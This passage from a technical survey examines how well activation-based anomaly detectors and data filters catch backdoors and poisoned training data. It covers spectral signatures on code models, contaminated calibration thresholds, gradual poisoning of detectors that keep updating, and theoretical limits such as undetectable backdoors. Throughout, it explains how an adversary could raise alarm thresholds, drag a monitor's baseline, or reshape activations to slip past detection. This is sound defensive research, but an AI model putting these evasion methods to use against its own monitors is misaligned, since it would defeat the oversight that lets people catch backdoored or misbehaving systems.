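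*GradSentry* (2026) proposes a way to avoid the first round when fine-tuning. Before training starts, it examines each example's gradient, the change the example would make to the model's output layer. It assumes that clean examples mostly reinforce directions the model already uses, while backdoor examples spread their changes over more directions.

### Tests on code models

Since the image experiments, researchers have tested spectral signatures on models that read or write code. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, poisoned models that summarise Python functions. When the trigger was present, the model described the function as loading safely from disk, whatever the function did. The researchers used three triggers: a fixed piece of code that has no effect, randomly generated code of the same kind, and an adaptive trigger whose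 form depends on the program. Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time, even when 1% of the training examples were poisoned.

The defence had three main settings: how many top directions to use, how many examples to remove, and which model's activations to examine. Le and colleagues compared the usual settings, including ten directions, with the best of 28 combinations. The table shows the attack's success rate after the defence, first with the usual settings and then with the best ones.

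| Trigger | 1% poison | 5% poison | 10% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 0%, 0% | 98%, 28% | 100%, 42% |
| Random code | 0%, 0% | 100%, 4% | 100%, 99% |
| Adaptive | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 39%, 14% |

The second figures are optimistic because the researchers picked the best settings after seeing which ones stopped each attack. A real defender wouldn't know the trigger, so they couldn't measure which settings worked.

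Surprisingly, the defence did best with the least poison. This may be partly because the settings tried in the search removed 10% or 15% of the data, at least ten times the amount of poison in the 1% attacks. In the 10% attacks, the same settings removed at most 1.5 times the amount of poison, so the defence could remove few clean examples by mistake without missing some of the poison.

The number of directions also made a large difference at 1% poison. Attacks succeeded 98% of the time on average when the defence used one to three directions, but 11% of the time when it used ten or more. This fits the explanation from the image experiments that a small amount of poison often doesn't show up in the directions of greatest variance. Le and colleagues recommend using fewer directions when there is more poison, but the benefit was only 6 percentage points at 5% poison and 2 points at 10%, less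 than the uncertainty in the averages.

Le and colleagues ran a smaller test on Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a more recent model, with 1% poison. Better settings reduced the attack's success rate from 25% to 12.5% for the adaptive trigger and from 100% to 50% for random code, but the rate stayed at 100% for fixed code. All these rates are multiples of 12.5%, which suggests very few test examples.

The failures on Qwen happened even though the filter had removed most of the poisoned examples. After filtering for the random-code trigger, about 0.04% of the remaining data was poisoned, which means the filter had removed roughly 96% of the poisoned examples, but the attack still succeeded at least half the time. If the number of poisoned examples determines whether an attack works, as Souly and colleagues found, removing 96% of a large number may still leave enough for the attack to work. Le and colleagues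 likewise found that the share of poison removed was a poor predictor of whether the defence worked, and that the share of the remaining data that was clean was a much better one.

Poison without a trigger is even harder to find. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested models that write Python code from a description. The attacker leaves each description unchanged but replaces its secure code with insecure code that does the same job. The model then learns to write insecure code for similar requests.

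Spectral signatures did best on the CodeT5+ model with 20% of the examples poisoned, but they found only a quarter of the poisoned examples, and half of the examples they flagged were clean. On CodeBERT, only 3% of the flagged examples were poisoned, compared with the 20% expected from picking at random. Grouping the activations into two clusters did little better, and sometimes labelled more than half of a clean dataset as poisoned.

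Spectral signatures probably worked poorly because these activations contained little information about the poison. They came from the encoder, the part of the model that reads the description, which the attacker had not changed. A more robust covariance can't reveal a difference that isn't in the activations. Improta's results may also understate what is possible with larger models, since the training set had only about 1,200 examples and the two models that wrote reasonable code had fewer than 230 million parameters each.

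A conventional security scanner that checks the code itself did better. With 5% poison, it found 35 of the 60 insecure examples and wrongly flagged 80 secure ones, while spectral signatures on CodeT5+ found about 17. With 20% poison, the scanner found 62% of the insecure examples, and 80% of the examples it flagged were insecure. The scanner has an advantage because it searches for specific, known coding mistakes, but this means it can't help against misbehaviour that nobody has described.

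Neither of these code studies tested SPECTRE or any other robust covariance estimate, so they don't show whether robust whitening would help on code as much as it did on images. Johnston and colleagues tested QUE on language models, but they whitened with trusted data, so their results don't show this either.

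## What does contamination do to the alarm threshold and to a detector that keeps updating?

A robust fit protects the mean and covariance from contamination, but contamination can still corrupt the alarm threshold. For a 1% false positive rate, an operator can set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores of held-back normal inputs, often called calibration inputs. This percentile withstands much less contamination than a robust covariance does.

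Suppose an operator has 10,000 calibration inputs and sets the cutoff at the 101st-highest score, so that 100 inputs score above it. If an adversary replaces 101 of the inputs with ones that score extremely high, the adversary controls the 101st-highest score and can raise the cutoff as far as they like. The threshold's breakdown point is therefore just over 1%. The breakdown point is generally about equal to the target false positive rate, so aiming for fewer false alarms makes the threshold more fragile.

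Smaller amounts of contamination cause a partial loss. The table assumes that normal scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that anomalies average 3 with the same spread, and that every planted input scores 10.

| Planted among 10,000 | Cutoff | Normal inputs flagged | Anomalies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 1% | 75% |
| 50 (0.5%) | 2.6 | 0.5% | 66% |
| 90 (0.9%) | 3.1 | 0.1% | 47% |
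| 100 (1%) | About 3.8 | About 0.01% | About 20% |
| 101 (1.01%) | 10 | 0% | 0% |

When 0.5% of inputs are planted, they make up half of the 100 inputs above the cutoff. The cutoff rises until only 50 normal inputs exceed it, and the detector misses about one in nine of the anomalies it used to catch.

A robust distance doesn't prevent this and can make it worse. Masking keeps a planted group's scores close to those of normal inputs. A robust fit makes those scores high again, which is what the operator wants for new inputs. But if the group is also among the calibration inputs, its members then take the places above the cutoff.

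The planted inputs don't have to resemble the later attack either. Unlike a covariance, a threshold is a single number with no direction, so any high-scoring input will raise it. Gibberish might be enough, and the threshold could also rise by accident if slightly more than 1% of the calibration inputs were garbled files or text in an unfamiliar language.

Planting copies of the attack is less effective than planting inputs that score higher than the attack. If 2% of the calibration inputs are of the same kind as the attack, the cutoff falls in the middle of their scores, and about half of new attacks still exceed it.

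Lowering the threshold to flood the operator with false alarms is much harder. If an adversary replaces 500 of the 10,000 inputs with very low-scoring ones, 100 of the remaining 9,500 normal inputs still exceed the threshold, so the false positive rate rises only from 1% to 1.05%.

### Turning scores into p-values

Conformal outlier detection is a more formal version of the percentile rule, with a guaranteed false positive rate. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe it as a wrapper that works with any detector. For a new input with score *s* and *n* calibration inputs, the p-value is

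*p* = (1 + number of calibration scores that are at least *s*) / (*n* + 1)

The detector raises an alarm if *p* is at most the target rate α. With 10,000 calibration inputs and a 1% target, it flags an input if at most 99 calibration inputs score at least as high.

*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (Araz and Spannowsky, 2026) gives the full argument for the guarantee, which is based on ranks. If the new input is normal and comes from the same source as the calibration inputs, its score is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 possible ranks, so the chance that it ranks among the top fraction α is at most α. The argument assumes nothing about the shape of the score distribution, so it avoids the problems of the chi-squared cutoff.

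Calibrating on clean inputs can also correct the false alarms caused by swamping. The distorted covariance would inflate the distances of these inputs as much as those of clean inputs in deployment, so the cutoff would rise to match and the false positive rate would return to its target. But calibration can't undo masking, because it changes only the cutoff and not the order in which the detector ranks inputs.

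The guarantee has limits even with clean data. No p-value can be smaller than 1/(*n* + 1), so a 0.1% target requires at least 999 calibration inputs. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, and Bates and colleagues warn that an operator with an unlucky set may get too many false alarms indefinitely. With 10,000 inputs and a 1% target, the actual false alarm rate will usually be between 0.8% and 1.2%. With 200 inputs and a 10% target, it could easily be 8% or 12%. Bates and colleagues offer stricter p-values whose guarantee holds for a given calibration set with a chosen probability, though these sometimes miss more anomalies.

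A more serious failure occurs when normal inputs during deployment differ from the calibration inputs. Araz and Spannowsky study searches for new particles, where physicists calibrate on collisions outside the mass range they are searching. In their test data, the anomaly score was correlated with mass, so ordinary collisions inside the range looked unusual. Those collisions alone would have counted as a 46-standard-deviation discovery. Reweighting the calibration data removed the false signal, but an operator has to notice such a difference before correcting for it.

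### What contaminated calibration data costs

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, worked out what happens when the calibration set contains *n*₀ normal inputs and *n*₁ outliers. They proved that a new normal input raises an alarm with probability at most

α − [*n*₁/(*n*₀ + 1)] · (1 − α − E[*F*])

where *F* is the share of the calibration outliers that score no higher than the cutoff, and E[*F*] is its average. If the detector works reasonably well, most of the outliers score above the cutoff and *F* is small. The term in round brackets is then positive, and the false positive rate falls below its target. With 50 planted inputs among 10,000 and *F* = 0, the formula gives 0.5%, the same as in the table above.

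If the outliers score unusually low, *F* can exceed 1 − α and the bound rises above the target. The bound is highest when *F* = 1, where it equals α(1 + *n*₁/(*n*₀ + 1)). With 5% contamination and a 1% target, the bound could reach about 1.05%, so contaminated calibration data can raise the false positive rate only slightly if the detector's scores are otherwise sound.

Statisticians call a test "conservative" when it raises fewer false alarms than its target allows. A conservative monitor misses more attacks than it would at its target rate, and an operator who checks only that the false positive rate is below the target would not notice.

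Bashari and colleagues measured this loss on nine datasets. In six of them, the normal inputs were CIFAR-10 photographs and the outliers came from other image collections. The table shows averages across those six at a 1% target. The last two columns compare the number of anomalies caught with the number caught without cleaning.

| Contamination | False positive rate without cleaning | After removing the highest scores | After labelling 50 inputs | Anomalies caught after labelling 50 | Anomalies caught with clean calibration data |
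|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 1.17 times | 1.17 times |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 1.52 times | 1.55 times |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% | 1.79 times | 1.96 times |

At 5% contamination, a detector calibrated on clean data would have caught almost twice as many anomalies. With a 3% target rate, it would have caught only 1.45 times as many. Contamination reduces detection most when it exceeds the target rate.

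Removing the highest-scoring calibration inputs sets the threshold too low, because some of them are normal. Suppose an operator removes the top 100 scores from 10,000 clean ones and then recalibrates to a 1% false positive rate on the remaining 9,900. Another 99 normal inputs lie above the new threshold in addition to the 100 removed, so the actual false positive rate is about 2%.

Bashari and colleagues' solution is to have a person label the 50 highest-scoring calibration inputs and remove only the true outliers. This recovered all or nearly all of the lost detection at 1% and 3% contamination, and most of it at 5%. Labelling 50 inputs chosen at random and calibrating only on the normal ones caught nothing at a 1% target, because 50 inputs can't produce a p-value below 1/51, or about 2%.

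The same approach would help in the example with 101 planted inputs, where labelling the top 50 would leave 51 and raise detection from zero to about 66%. With 500 planted inputs, 50 labels would achieve almost nothing, and the operator would have to read several hundred inputs. Bashari and colleagues proved that the false positive rate stays close to its target or below it for up to α(*n* + 1) labels, or 100 in this case. Larger numbers of labels also worked in their experiments.

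Their results assume that the outliers are not adversarial and that the person labels them correctly. A backdoor trigger may look like an ordinary phrase, so the person could approve it. If the person keeps harmless gibberish, the threshold stays high, but if they remove it, similar harmless inputs will raise alarms later.

Contamination can make other conformal methods too strict or too lenient. *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses* (2026) examines a procedure that selects promising candidates by predicting an outcome for each one. The procedure missed many good candidates when errors lowered the outcomes in its calibration data, and made too many false selections when errors raised them. Even errors that averaged zero reduced the share of good candidates it found by more than 20%.

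### How many alarms are real?

Suppose a service receives a million inputs a day, ten of them anomalous, and the detector catches 80% of anomalies with a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| | Inputs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous | 10 | 8 |
| Normal | 999,990 | About 1,000 |

Only about 0.8% of the alarms are real, and reviewing every alarm would take 50 hours a day at three minutes each. In such cases, Bates and colleagues recommend controlling the false discovery rate. That rate is the expected share of flagged inputs that are normal, about 99% here.

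The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits this rate to a chosen level *q*. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th p-value is at most *kq*/*m*, and flags the first *k* inputs. Conformal p-values depend on one another because they share a calibration set, but Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure still keeps the rate at or below *q* on average.

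To catch the same eight anomalies with no more than half the alarms false, the operator would flag 16 inputs. The 16th p-value could be at most 16 × 0.5 / 1,000,000, or 0.0008%. A p-value that small requires about 125,000 calibration inputs, and the new input must score higher than all of them. A single high-scoring contaminant in the calibration set would then block the alarms.

This can happen without an adversary. If the operator takes the 125,000 calibration inputs from the same traffic without checking them, they will contain 1.25 anomalies on average. Labelling the highest-scoring inputs is therefore especially useful here, since reading a few dozen could remove the contaminants that matter.

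### How far can an adversary move an updating detector?

Normal traffic changes over time, so an operator may refit the detector regularly on recent inputs. Refitting only on inputs that passed the detector keeps extreme planted examples out of the training data. But an adversary can submit inputs that barely pass, wait for refitting to shift the detector towards them, and then submit slightly more unusual ones.

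Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed this attack on a simple detector that accepts any input within a fixed distance *r* of the mean and updates the mean after each accepted input. They assume the adversary knows the detector's current state. The adversary's best strategy is to place each input at the edge of the accepted region, on the line from the current mean to the target. The displacement *D* is how far the mean has moved towards the target, in multiples of *r*.

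If the detector started with *n* inputs and keeps all its data, *i* planted inputs can move the mean by at most

*D* ≤ ln(1 + *i*/*n*)

so the adversary needs at least *n*(e^*D* − 1) inputs. Kloft and Laskov credit Nelson and Joseph with the first analysis of this case, in 2006. The effort grows exponentially because each new input has less influence on an ever larger average.

However, a detector that never discards anything adapts slowly to legitimate change. If it instead gives each new input a fixed weight of 1/*n*, as though it always held *n* inputs, the displacement is

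*D* = *i*/*n*

and the effort grows only linearly. The same formula holds on average if the detector replaces a randomly chosen input each time. A detector that discards its oldest input is even easier to move. Once planted inputs fill the whole window, the mean moves about 2*r* for every *n* inputs. Replacing the input most similar to the new one doesn't solve the problem either. In simulations, the displacement was still linear, and in high dimensions it was faster than under the fixed-weight rule.

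These formulas assume that every new input comes from the adversary. If the adversary controls only a fraction *ν* of the inputs, normal traffic keeps pulling the mean back. Provided the detector accepts all the normal inputs, the expected displacement under the fixed-weight rule never exceeds

*ν*/(1 − *ν*)

however long the attack lasts. The table shows the effort required when *n* is 10,000.

| Data kept | Adversary's share of new inputs | Planted inputs to move the mean by *r* | Planted inputs to move it by 5*r* |
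|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | At least 17,183 | At least 1.47 million |
| Fixed weight, *n* = 10,000 | 100% | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Fixed weight, *n* = 10,000 | 20% | Out of reach (limit 0.25*r*) | Out of reach |

The limit could fail if the mean moved far enough for the detector to start rejecting normal inputs, because they would no longer pull it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard that restores a safe earlier state whenever the false positive rate exceeds a cap α. The expected displacement is then at most

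[*ν* + α(1 − *ν*)] / [(1 − *ν*)(1 − α)]

With 5% of the traffic and a 0.5% cap, this is 0.058, only slightly above the 0.053 from the simpler formula.

Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on web requests recorded over ten days at a research institute, with 20 real exploits as targets. The mean had to move by between 0.058*r* and 0.179*r* before the detector accepted the exploits, so the formula predicted that an adversary would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. Simulations agreed closely with this prediction. The attack succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14% for the most distant exploit, and succeeded with 6% and failed with 4.5% for the nearest.

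The required share of traffic could also be small for activations. For example, a detector with 4,096 dimensions, each with variance 1, and a squared-distance cutoff of 4,310 has a radius *r* of about 66. An anomaly 20 standard deviations from the mean in one direction would pass about half the time once the mean had moved 5.4 standard deviations (0.08*r*) towards it. According to the formula, moving the mean that far would take 7.6% of the traffic.

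That figure assumes the adversary can produce an activation that is extreme in one direction and exactly average in all the others. Real prompts vary in every direction, and this variation already accounts for about 4,096 of the allowed 4,310. The adversary can therefore move an activation only about 14.6 standard deviations in the chosen direction, so they would need roughly 27% of the traffic.

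If a detector also refits its covariance, an adversary can use planted inputs to gradually widen the normal range as well as move its centre. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) evaluates poisoning attacks on a network monitor based on principal component analysis, which depends on estimated variances, and develops a defence.

Kloft and Laskov kept the radius fixed because updating it would expose it to poisoning too. Updating the threshold can cause trouble even without an adversary. Suppose an operator discards every flagged input and resets the cutoff each day to the 99th percentile of the inputs that passed. Each reset cuts off another 1% of the normal inputs that still pass. After ten resets, the detector would flag about 10% of normal inputs, and after 30, about 27%. But if the operator keeps the flagged inputs for calibration, any high-scoring attacks among them will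 raise the threshold. The operator can avoid both problems by labelling some of the flagged inputs, as with a fixed calibration set.

### When a filter misses a little each round

The limit on displacement depends on normal inputs counteracting the planted ones. But ordinary examples may do little to weaken a backdoor, because they don't contain its trigger. Wang and colleagues found that filters that worked well in any single round of federated learning eventually failed as training continued, an effect they call backdoor leakage.

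In their experiments, a server picked 50 clients per round, and 3% of them were malicious. The researchers ran 12,000 rounds with several existing defences, including two versions of SPECTRE, the robust filter that had worked well on poisoned image datasets. The attack's success rate eventually approached 100% on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, 85% on CIFAR-100 and 70% on Tiny ImageNet.

Even a good filter lets many malicious updates through over that many rounds. When 3% of clients are malicious, an average of 1.5 of them take part in each round. A filter that caught 90% of their updates would still miss about one every seven rounds, or 1,800 over the whole experiment.

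Stopping training early can help, because a model may learn its main task before it learns the backdoor. With 3% malicious clients, the digit classifier reached 99% accuracy while the attack still succeeded no more than 1% of the time. With 25%, the model learned the backdoor first. Wang and colleagues therefore combine early stopping with filtering, which lowers the malicious share. Their method, shadow learning, uses two models:

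1. A "backbone" model trains continuously on all the data, including the poison, so it keeps up with changes in normal data.
2. A "shadow" model starts from scratch, trains only on filtered data, and stops early. The server replaces it with a new one when the data for the attacker's target class change.
3. The backbone classifies each input. If it chooses the class that the attacker is targeting, the shadow model makes the final decision.

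With 3% malicious clients, this defense reduced the attack's success rate to 0.13% on digits and 0.92% on CIFAR-10. It also remained effective against larger attacks. The table compares its results after 1,200 rounds on digits with those of the version of SPECTRE that examines activations.

| Malicious clients | Attack success on digits, SPECTRE | Digits, shadow learning | CIFAR-10, SPECTRE | CIFAR-10, shadow learning |
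|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 99% | 0.7% | 76% | 1.4% |
| 45% | 100% | 5% | 91% | 19% |

The main version assumes the defender knows which class the attacker is targeting. Otherwise, the server can train a shadow model for each candidate class and keep those whose filters best separate the suspicious clients from the rest. This still worked well on the ten digits, but an open-ended language model has no short list of classes to try.

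Shadow learning also did worse when honest clients had few examples of the target class. In one test, they had so few that 64% of the examples labelled with that class were poisoned, and the attack succeeded 75% of the time. Stopping the shadow model earlier cut the attack's success rate to 34% and lowered overall accuracy by about one percentage point. An attacker can also concentrate malicious clients in the rounds when the server fits its filter. When 30% of clients were malicious on average, the defence kept the attack's success rate below 5% if the malicious share in those rounds was below 40%, but did worse above that.

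Whether similar leakage affects an activation detector depends on how the detector stores information from past inputs. If it uses a mean over a fixed window, planted inputs gradually drop out, and normal traffic limits their effect. A nearest-neighbour detector that never discards data accumulates them. If one planted example got past the filter every seven refits, a detector with *k* = 50 would have 50 of them after 350 refits, enough to hide similar anomalies. Rebuilding the reference set from newly filtered data would prevent this build-up, much as restarting the shadow model does. However, Wang and colleagues tested their approach only on image classifiers.

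## What is left to detect when anomalous activations are made to look normal?

Robust statistics protects the estimates of normal behaviour, but an adversary can leave those estimates alone and change the anomalous activations instead. In the 4,096-dimensional example, where the anomalies lay 100 standard deviations from the clean mean, contaminating 1% of the reference set lowered their average squared distance from 14,096 to about 4,193. A good robust estimator could restore most of that lost distance. But if the adversary leaves the reference set clean and retrains the model so that the trigger moves the activation by only 5 standard deviations, the average squared distance is 4,121, well within the normal variation around 4,096. A robust estimator can't help with this attack, because the mean and covariance are already correct.

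Contaminated data makes the detector learn the wrong description of normal activations. A reshaped model or a crafted input instead produces anomalous activations that fit the correct description, so the detector can't separate them from normal ones.

### The most that any detector can catch

Let *P* be the distribution of normal activations and *Q* the distribution of anomalous ones. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of activations:

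TV(*P*, *Q*) = max over all sets *A* of |*Q*(*A*) − *P*(*A*)|

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

Any detector with a fixed threshold divides activations into a set *A* that it flags and a set that it passes. Its false positive rate *f* is *P*(*A*), and the share of anomalies it catches is *Q*(*A*). By the definition above, *Q*(*A*) − *P*(*A*) is at most the total variation distance, so

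share of anomalies caught ≤ *f* + TV(*P*, *Q*)

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) derive the same bound for detectors that try to tell machine-written text from human writing, and give the matching limit on AUROC, ½ + TV − TV²/2.

At a distance of 0.1, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.595, and none with a false positive rate of 1% can catch more than 11% of anomalies. At that false positive rate, a service that receives a million inputs a day, ten of them anomalous, would catch at most about one of the ten and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

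The bound holds however the operator processes the activations. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) explains that the overlap is a property of the observation, not the classifier, so reducing the observation to a cruder score may lose separation but cannot create it. Combining detectors that read the same activation therefore can't raise the limit, but observing another layer or more of the answer can.

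Anomalies are also easier to detect when the operator can collect several independent samples from the same source. Chakraborty and colleagues show that the distance between all-normal and all-anomalous collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of samples grows. Suppose anomalies differ from normal activations by a shift of 0.25 standard deviations in one known direction, so that the distance for a single activation is about 0.1. At a 1% false positive rate, the best detector catches 1.9% of anomalies individually. If it can average 100 activations that are either all normal or all anomalous, it catches 57% of the anomalous groups, and with 400 it catches 99.6%. Averaging might therefore expose an account that uses a backdoor hundreds of times, but it wouldn't stop an adversary who needs to use it only once.

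### Failing well before the limit

A Mahalanobis detector can miss anomalies that are easy to separate from normal activations, because it uses only a mean and a covariance. The table gives three examples in 4,096 dimensions. In each, the operator knows the true mean and covariance and sets the false positive rate to 1%.

| Anomalous activations | Total variation distance | Upper limit on share caught | Caught by the best detector | Caught by Mahalanobis distance |
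|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted by 0.25 standard deviations in one direction | 0.10 | 11% | 1.9% | 1% |
| Shifted by 5 standard deviations in one direction | 0.99 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 2% |
| Halfway between two clusters of normal activations | Almost 1 | 100% | Almost 100% | 1% |

The "best detector" is designed using knowledge of what the anomalies look like. For the shift of 5 standard deviations, it uses only the direction of the shift, while the Mahalanobis distance also includes random variation from the other 4,095 directions.

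In the last row, normal activations form two equal groups, centred 10 units either side of the overall mean, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. Code and conversation might form groups like these. An anomaly at the overall mean lies 10 standard deviations from both groups, but its Mahalanobis distance is slightly smaller than a normal activation's. An adversary can therefore evade this detector by putting anomalies where the mean and covariance don't distinguish them from normal activations, even if they are still abnormal.

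Both kinds of failure can occur without an adversary. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used pictures of dogs as anomalies. The classifier was not trained to tell cats from dogs, so the activations for the two overlapped heavily and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.537.

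Li and colleagues also estimated how much of the separation between normal and anomalous activations the Mahalanobis distance fails to use. For four larger classifiers, they trained a linear classifier on labelled normal and anomalous activations to approximate the best possible detector, though a non-linear one might do better. Much of the performance gap between the linear classifier and the Mahalanobis distance came from irrelevant directions. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful principal directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But Li and colleagues needed the anomalies to choose those directions, and in one of the four larger classifiers, the directions that worked best for one set of anomalies made others harder to detect.

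Knowing the full distribution of normal activations wouldn't solve this either. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that a probability density depends on the coordinates used to describe the data. Stretching one region tenfold along a single axis cuts the density there to a tenth, so a detector that flags low densities may start flagging inputs it used to pass. The stretching doesn't change which activations are normal, so it has no effect on the total variation distance.

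Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a stronger result. If the data can take infinitely many values, then even a detector that knows the clean distribution exactly, but not the attack, will do no better than guessing for some combination of clean data and backdoor. This remains true even if the attacker must keep the clean and backdoored distributions almost completely separate, with a total variation distance of 0.999. If the number of possible values is finite, detection becomes possible with enough training examples, but for images the size of those in CIFAR-10, an error rate of 10% would require at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ examples.

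In the theorem, the adversary can choose the clean data as well as the attack, which is more freedom than most real adversaries have. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can work in specific scenarios. They conclude that no detector can be universal, so each has to account for the attacker or make specific assumptions about the data or the backdoor.

### Can a defender recognise a trigger?

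Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who sees the whole model instead of only a set of activations. They describe the problem as a game about functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f* from a known class.
2. Chance selects a trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
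3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It must give the opposite answer to *f* on the trigger, but may disagree with *f* on at most a fraction *η* of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, and has to tell which.

The defender gets a complete description of the function and can sample ordinary inputs. The trigger must be random for defence to be possible. If the attacker could choose it, nothing would distinguish the original function from the backdoored one.

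The answer depends on the class of functions and the defender's computing time. The VC dimension *V* of a class, a measure of its flexibility, is the largest number of inputs to which its functions can assign every possible combination of answers. "Efficient" means that the time required grows no faster than a power of the problem's size.

| Class of functions | Defender's computing time | Can the defender win almost every time? |
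|---|---|---|
| Any class with VC dimension *V* | Unlimited | Only if *η* is much smaller than 1/*V* |
| Any class that is efficiently learnable from examples | Efficient | Yes, if *η* is small enough |
| Decision trees of moderate size, with all inputs equally likely | About the time to evaluate one tree | Yes, if *η* is small enough |
| Logical circuits of moderate size | Efficient | No, under two cryptographic assumptions |

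In the first row, the defender's chance of error is about *Vη*, ignoring constants, and is capped at 50%, the error rate of guessing. If *V* is a billion, the defender can reliably detect the backdoor only if it affects far fewer than one input in a billion. Rarer backdoors are easier to detect in this game because the attacker can change fewer of the function's answers.

To detect the trigger, the defender takes a small sample of ordinary inputs, learns a new function from the model's answers to them, and uses it to predict the answer to the suspicious input. The sample will usually contain no inputs on which the backdoor changed the answer, so the prediction tends to match the original function's. The defender repeats this many times and rejects the input if most of the predictions disagree with the model's answer. If the learning algorithm is efficient, so is the procedure, which gives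 the second row of the table. Christiano and colleagues also found classes that a defender can protect efficiently but can't learn efficiently, so the converse is false.

The result in the last row is the main obstacle for a monitor. It assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It also assumes efficient indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting programs so that no efficient method can tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs with the same behaviour. Under these assumptions, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing against every circuit, even when the backdoor changes a single answer. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win in the same situation, so the two cases can be told apart in principle, but doing so takes too much computation.

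A large enough neural network can imitate any such circuit, so no efficient detector can work on every network, even if it reads every activation.

A simpler example in the same paper, found by Thomas Read, shows how a backdoor can hide from anomaly detection without any cryptography. The original formula outputs 1 when the last two of its *n* input bits are both 1. The backdoored formula gives a different output on only one input, the trigger, but each of its logic gates receives each possible combination of signals at least one eighth of the time. A detector that looks for unusual activity at individual gates would therefore not flag the trigger. Checking all the gates together doesn't help in an obvious way either, because every input produces an equally rare combination.

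The defender can expose this backdoor by rewriting the formula as an equivalent one, part of which outputs 1 on the trigger but on only one in 2ⁿ⁻¹ of all inputs, or about one in 524,000 for n = 20 bits. Christiano and colleagues suggest such rewriting as a possible defence, but they have few examples of defences that work by examining a function's internal mechanism.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

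Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a company that pays someone else to train a classifier. They prove two results about whether the company can find a backdoor in the model it receives:

- **With query access only:** if one-way functions exist, a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier such that nobody without the secret key can efficiently find even one input on which the original and backdoored versions differ.
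- **With full access to the weights and training data:** if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, a trainer can plant a backdoor in one type of network such that no efficient test can distinguish it from an honestly trained one.

The second result applies to methods that search for poison in activations. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that spectral signatures and SPECTRE must fail on these networks unless they can solve the underlying mathematical problem. This would be true even with a perfect robust estimate of the covariance.

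However, the second result covers networks with one hidden layer, in which the first set of weights is random and only the output weights are trained. Training usually adjusts all of a network's weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoor could survive that. The theorem also concerns recognising a backdoored model, whereas a monitor has to recognise a triggered input, which may be easier. The attacker triggers this backdoor by adding the same secret vector to any input, so anyone who compares one triggered input with its original learns the vector.

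A defender could also try to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues do this for small triggers by averaging the classifier's outputs over noisy copies of each input, but an attacker who knows the amount of noise can use a larger trigger. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) proves that, for some kinds of data, a defender who can only query the model can't repair it more efficiently than by relearning the task from random examples.

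### Is detection easier than giving the right answer?

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that detecting manipulated inputs is closely linked to classifying them correctly, although many researchers have assumed that detection is easier. Suppose a classifier with a detector correctly classifies a clean image *x*, and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within distance *r* of it. Then one can build a classifier that has no option to reject and is correct on every version within *r*/2.

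The new classifier uses the original classifier's label whenever the detector accepts the altered image. Otherwise, it searches within *r*/2 of the altered image for one that the detector accepts. The search always succeeds, because the clean image is within that distance and the detector accepts it. Any image it finds is within *r* of the clean image, so the original classifier labels it correctly.

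The search may take far too long to be practical, but the result can still be used to check claims about detectors. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied much more robust classifiers than anyone had built. One of the 12 came from the 2018 work that introduced Mahalanobis scoring for neural networks. Its results on CIFAR-10 implied a classifier with at least 81% accuracy against changes of up to 10 brightness levels out of 255, while the best classifier at the time reached 59%.

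These detectors could be an unnoticed breakthrough in classification, but Tramèr thinks it more likely that the tests were too weak. Most of the tests used a fixed set of attacks that ignored the detector, and stronger attacks later broke several of the detectors completely. A detector could still beat the best classifiers if unlimited search at test time is a real advantage. Tramèr found little evidence that it is, since robust classifiers seem to be limited more by a lack of data than of computing power.

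The theorem doesn't transfer directly to most attacks on language models. It requires a clean input with a known correct answer and a measure of how far the attacker can move from that input, but a harmful prompt may not be a small change to any such input. The warning about weak tests still applies. Min and colleagues' results on jailbreaks, for example, come from attacks that weren't designed to evade their monitor.

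### How much should these results worry an operator?

Researchers have defeated activation monitors in practice by training models against them and by optimising inputs against them. But a real adversary might find this harder than the theorems suggest.

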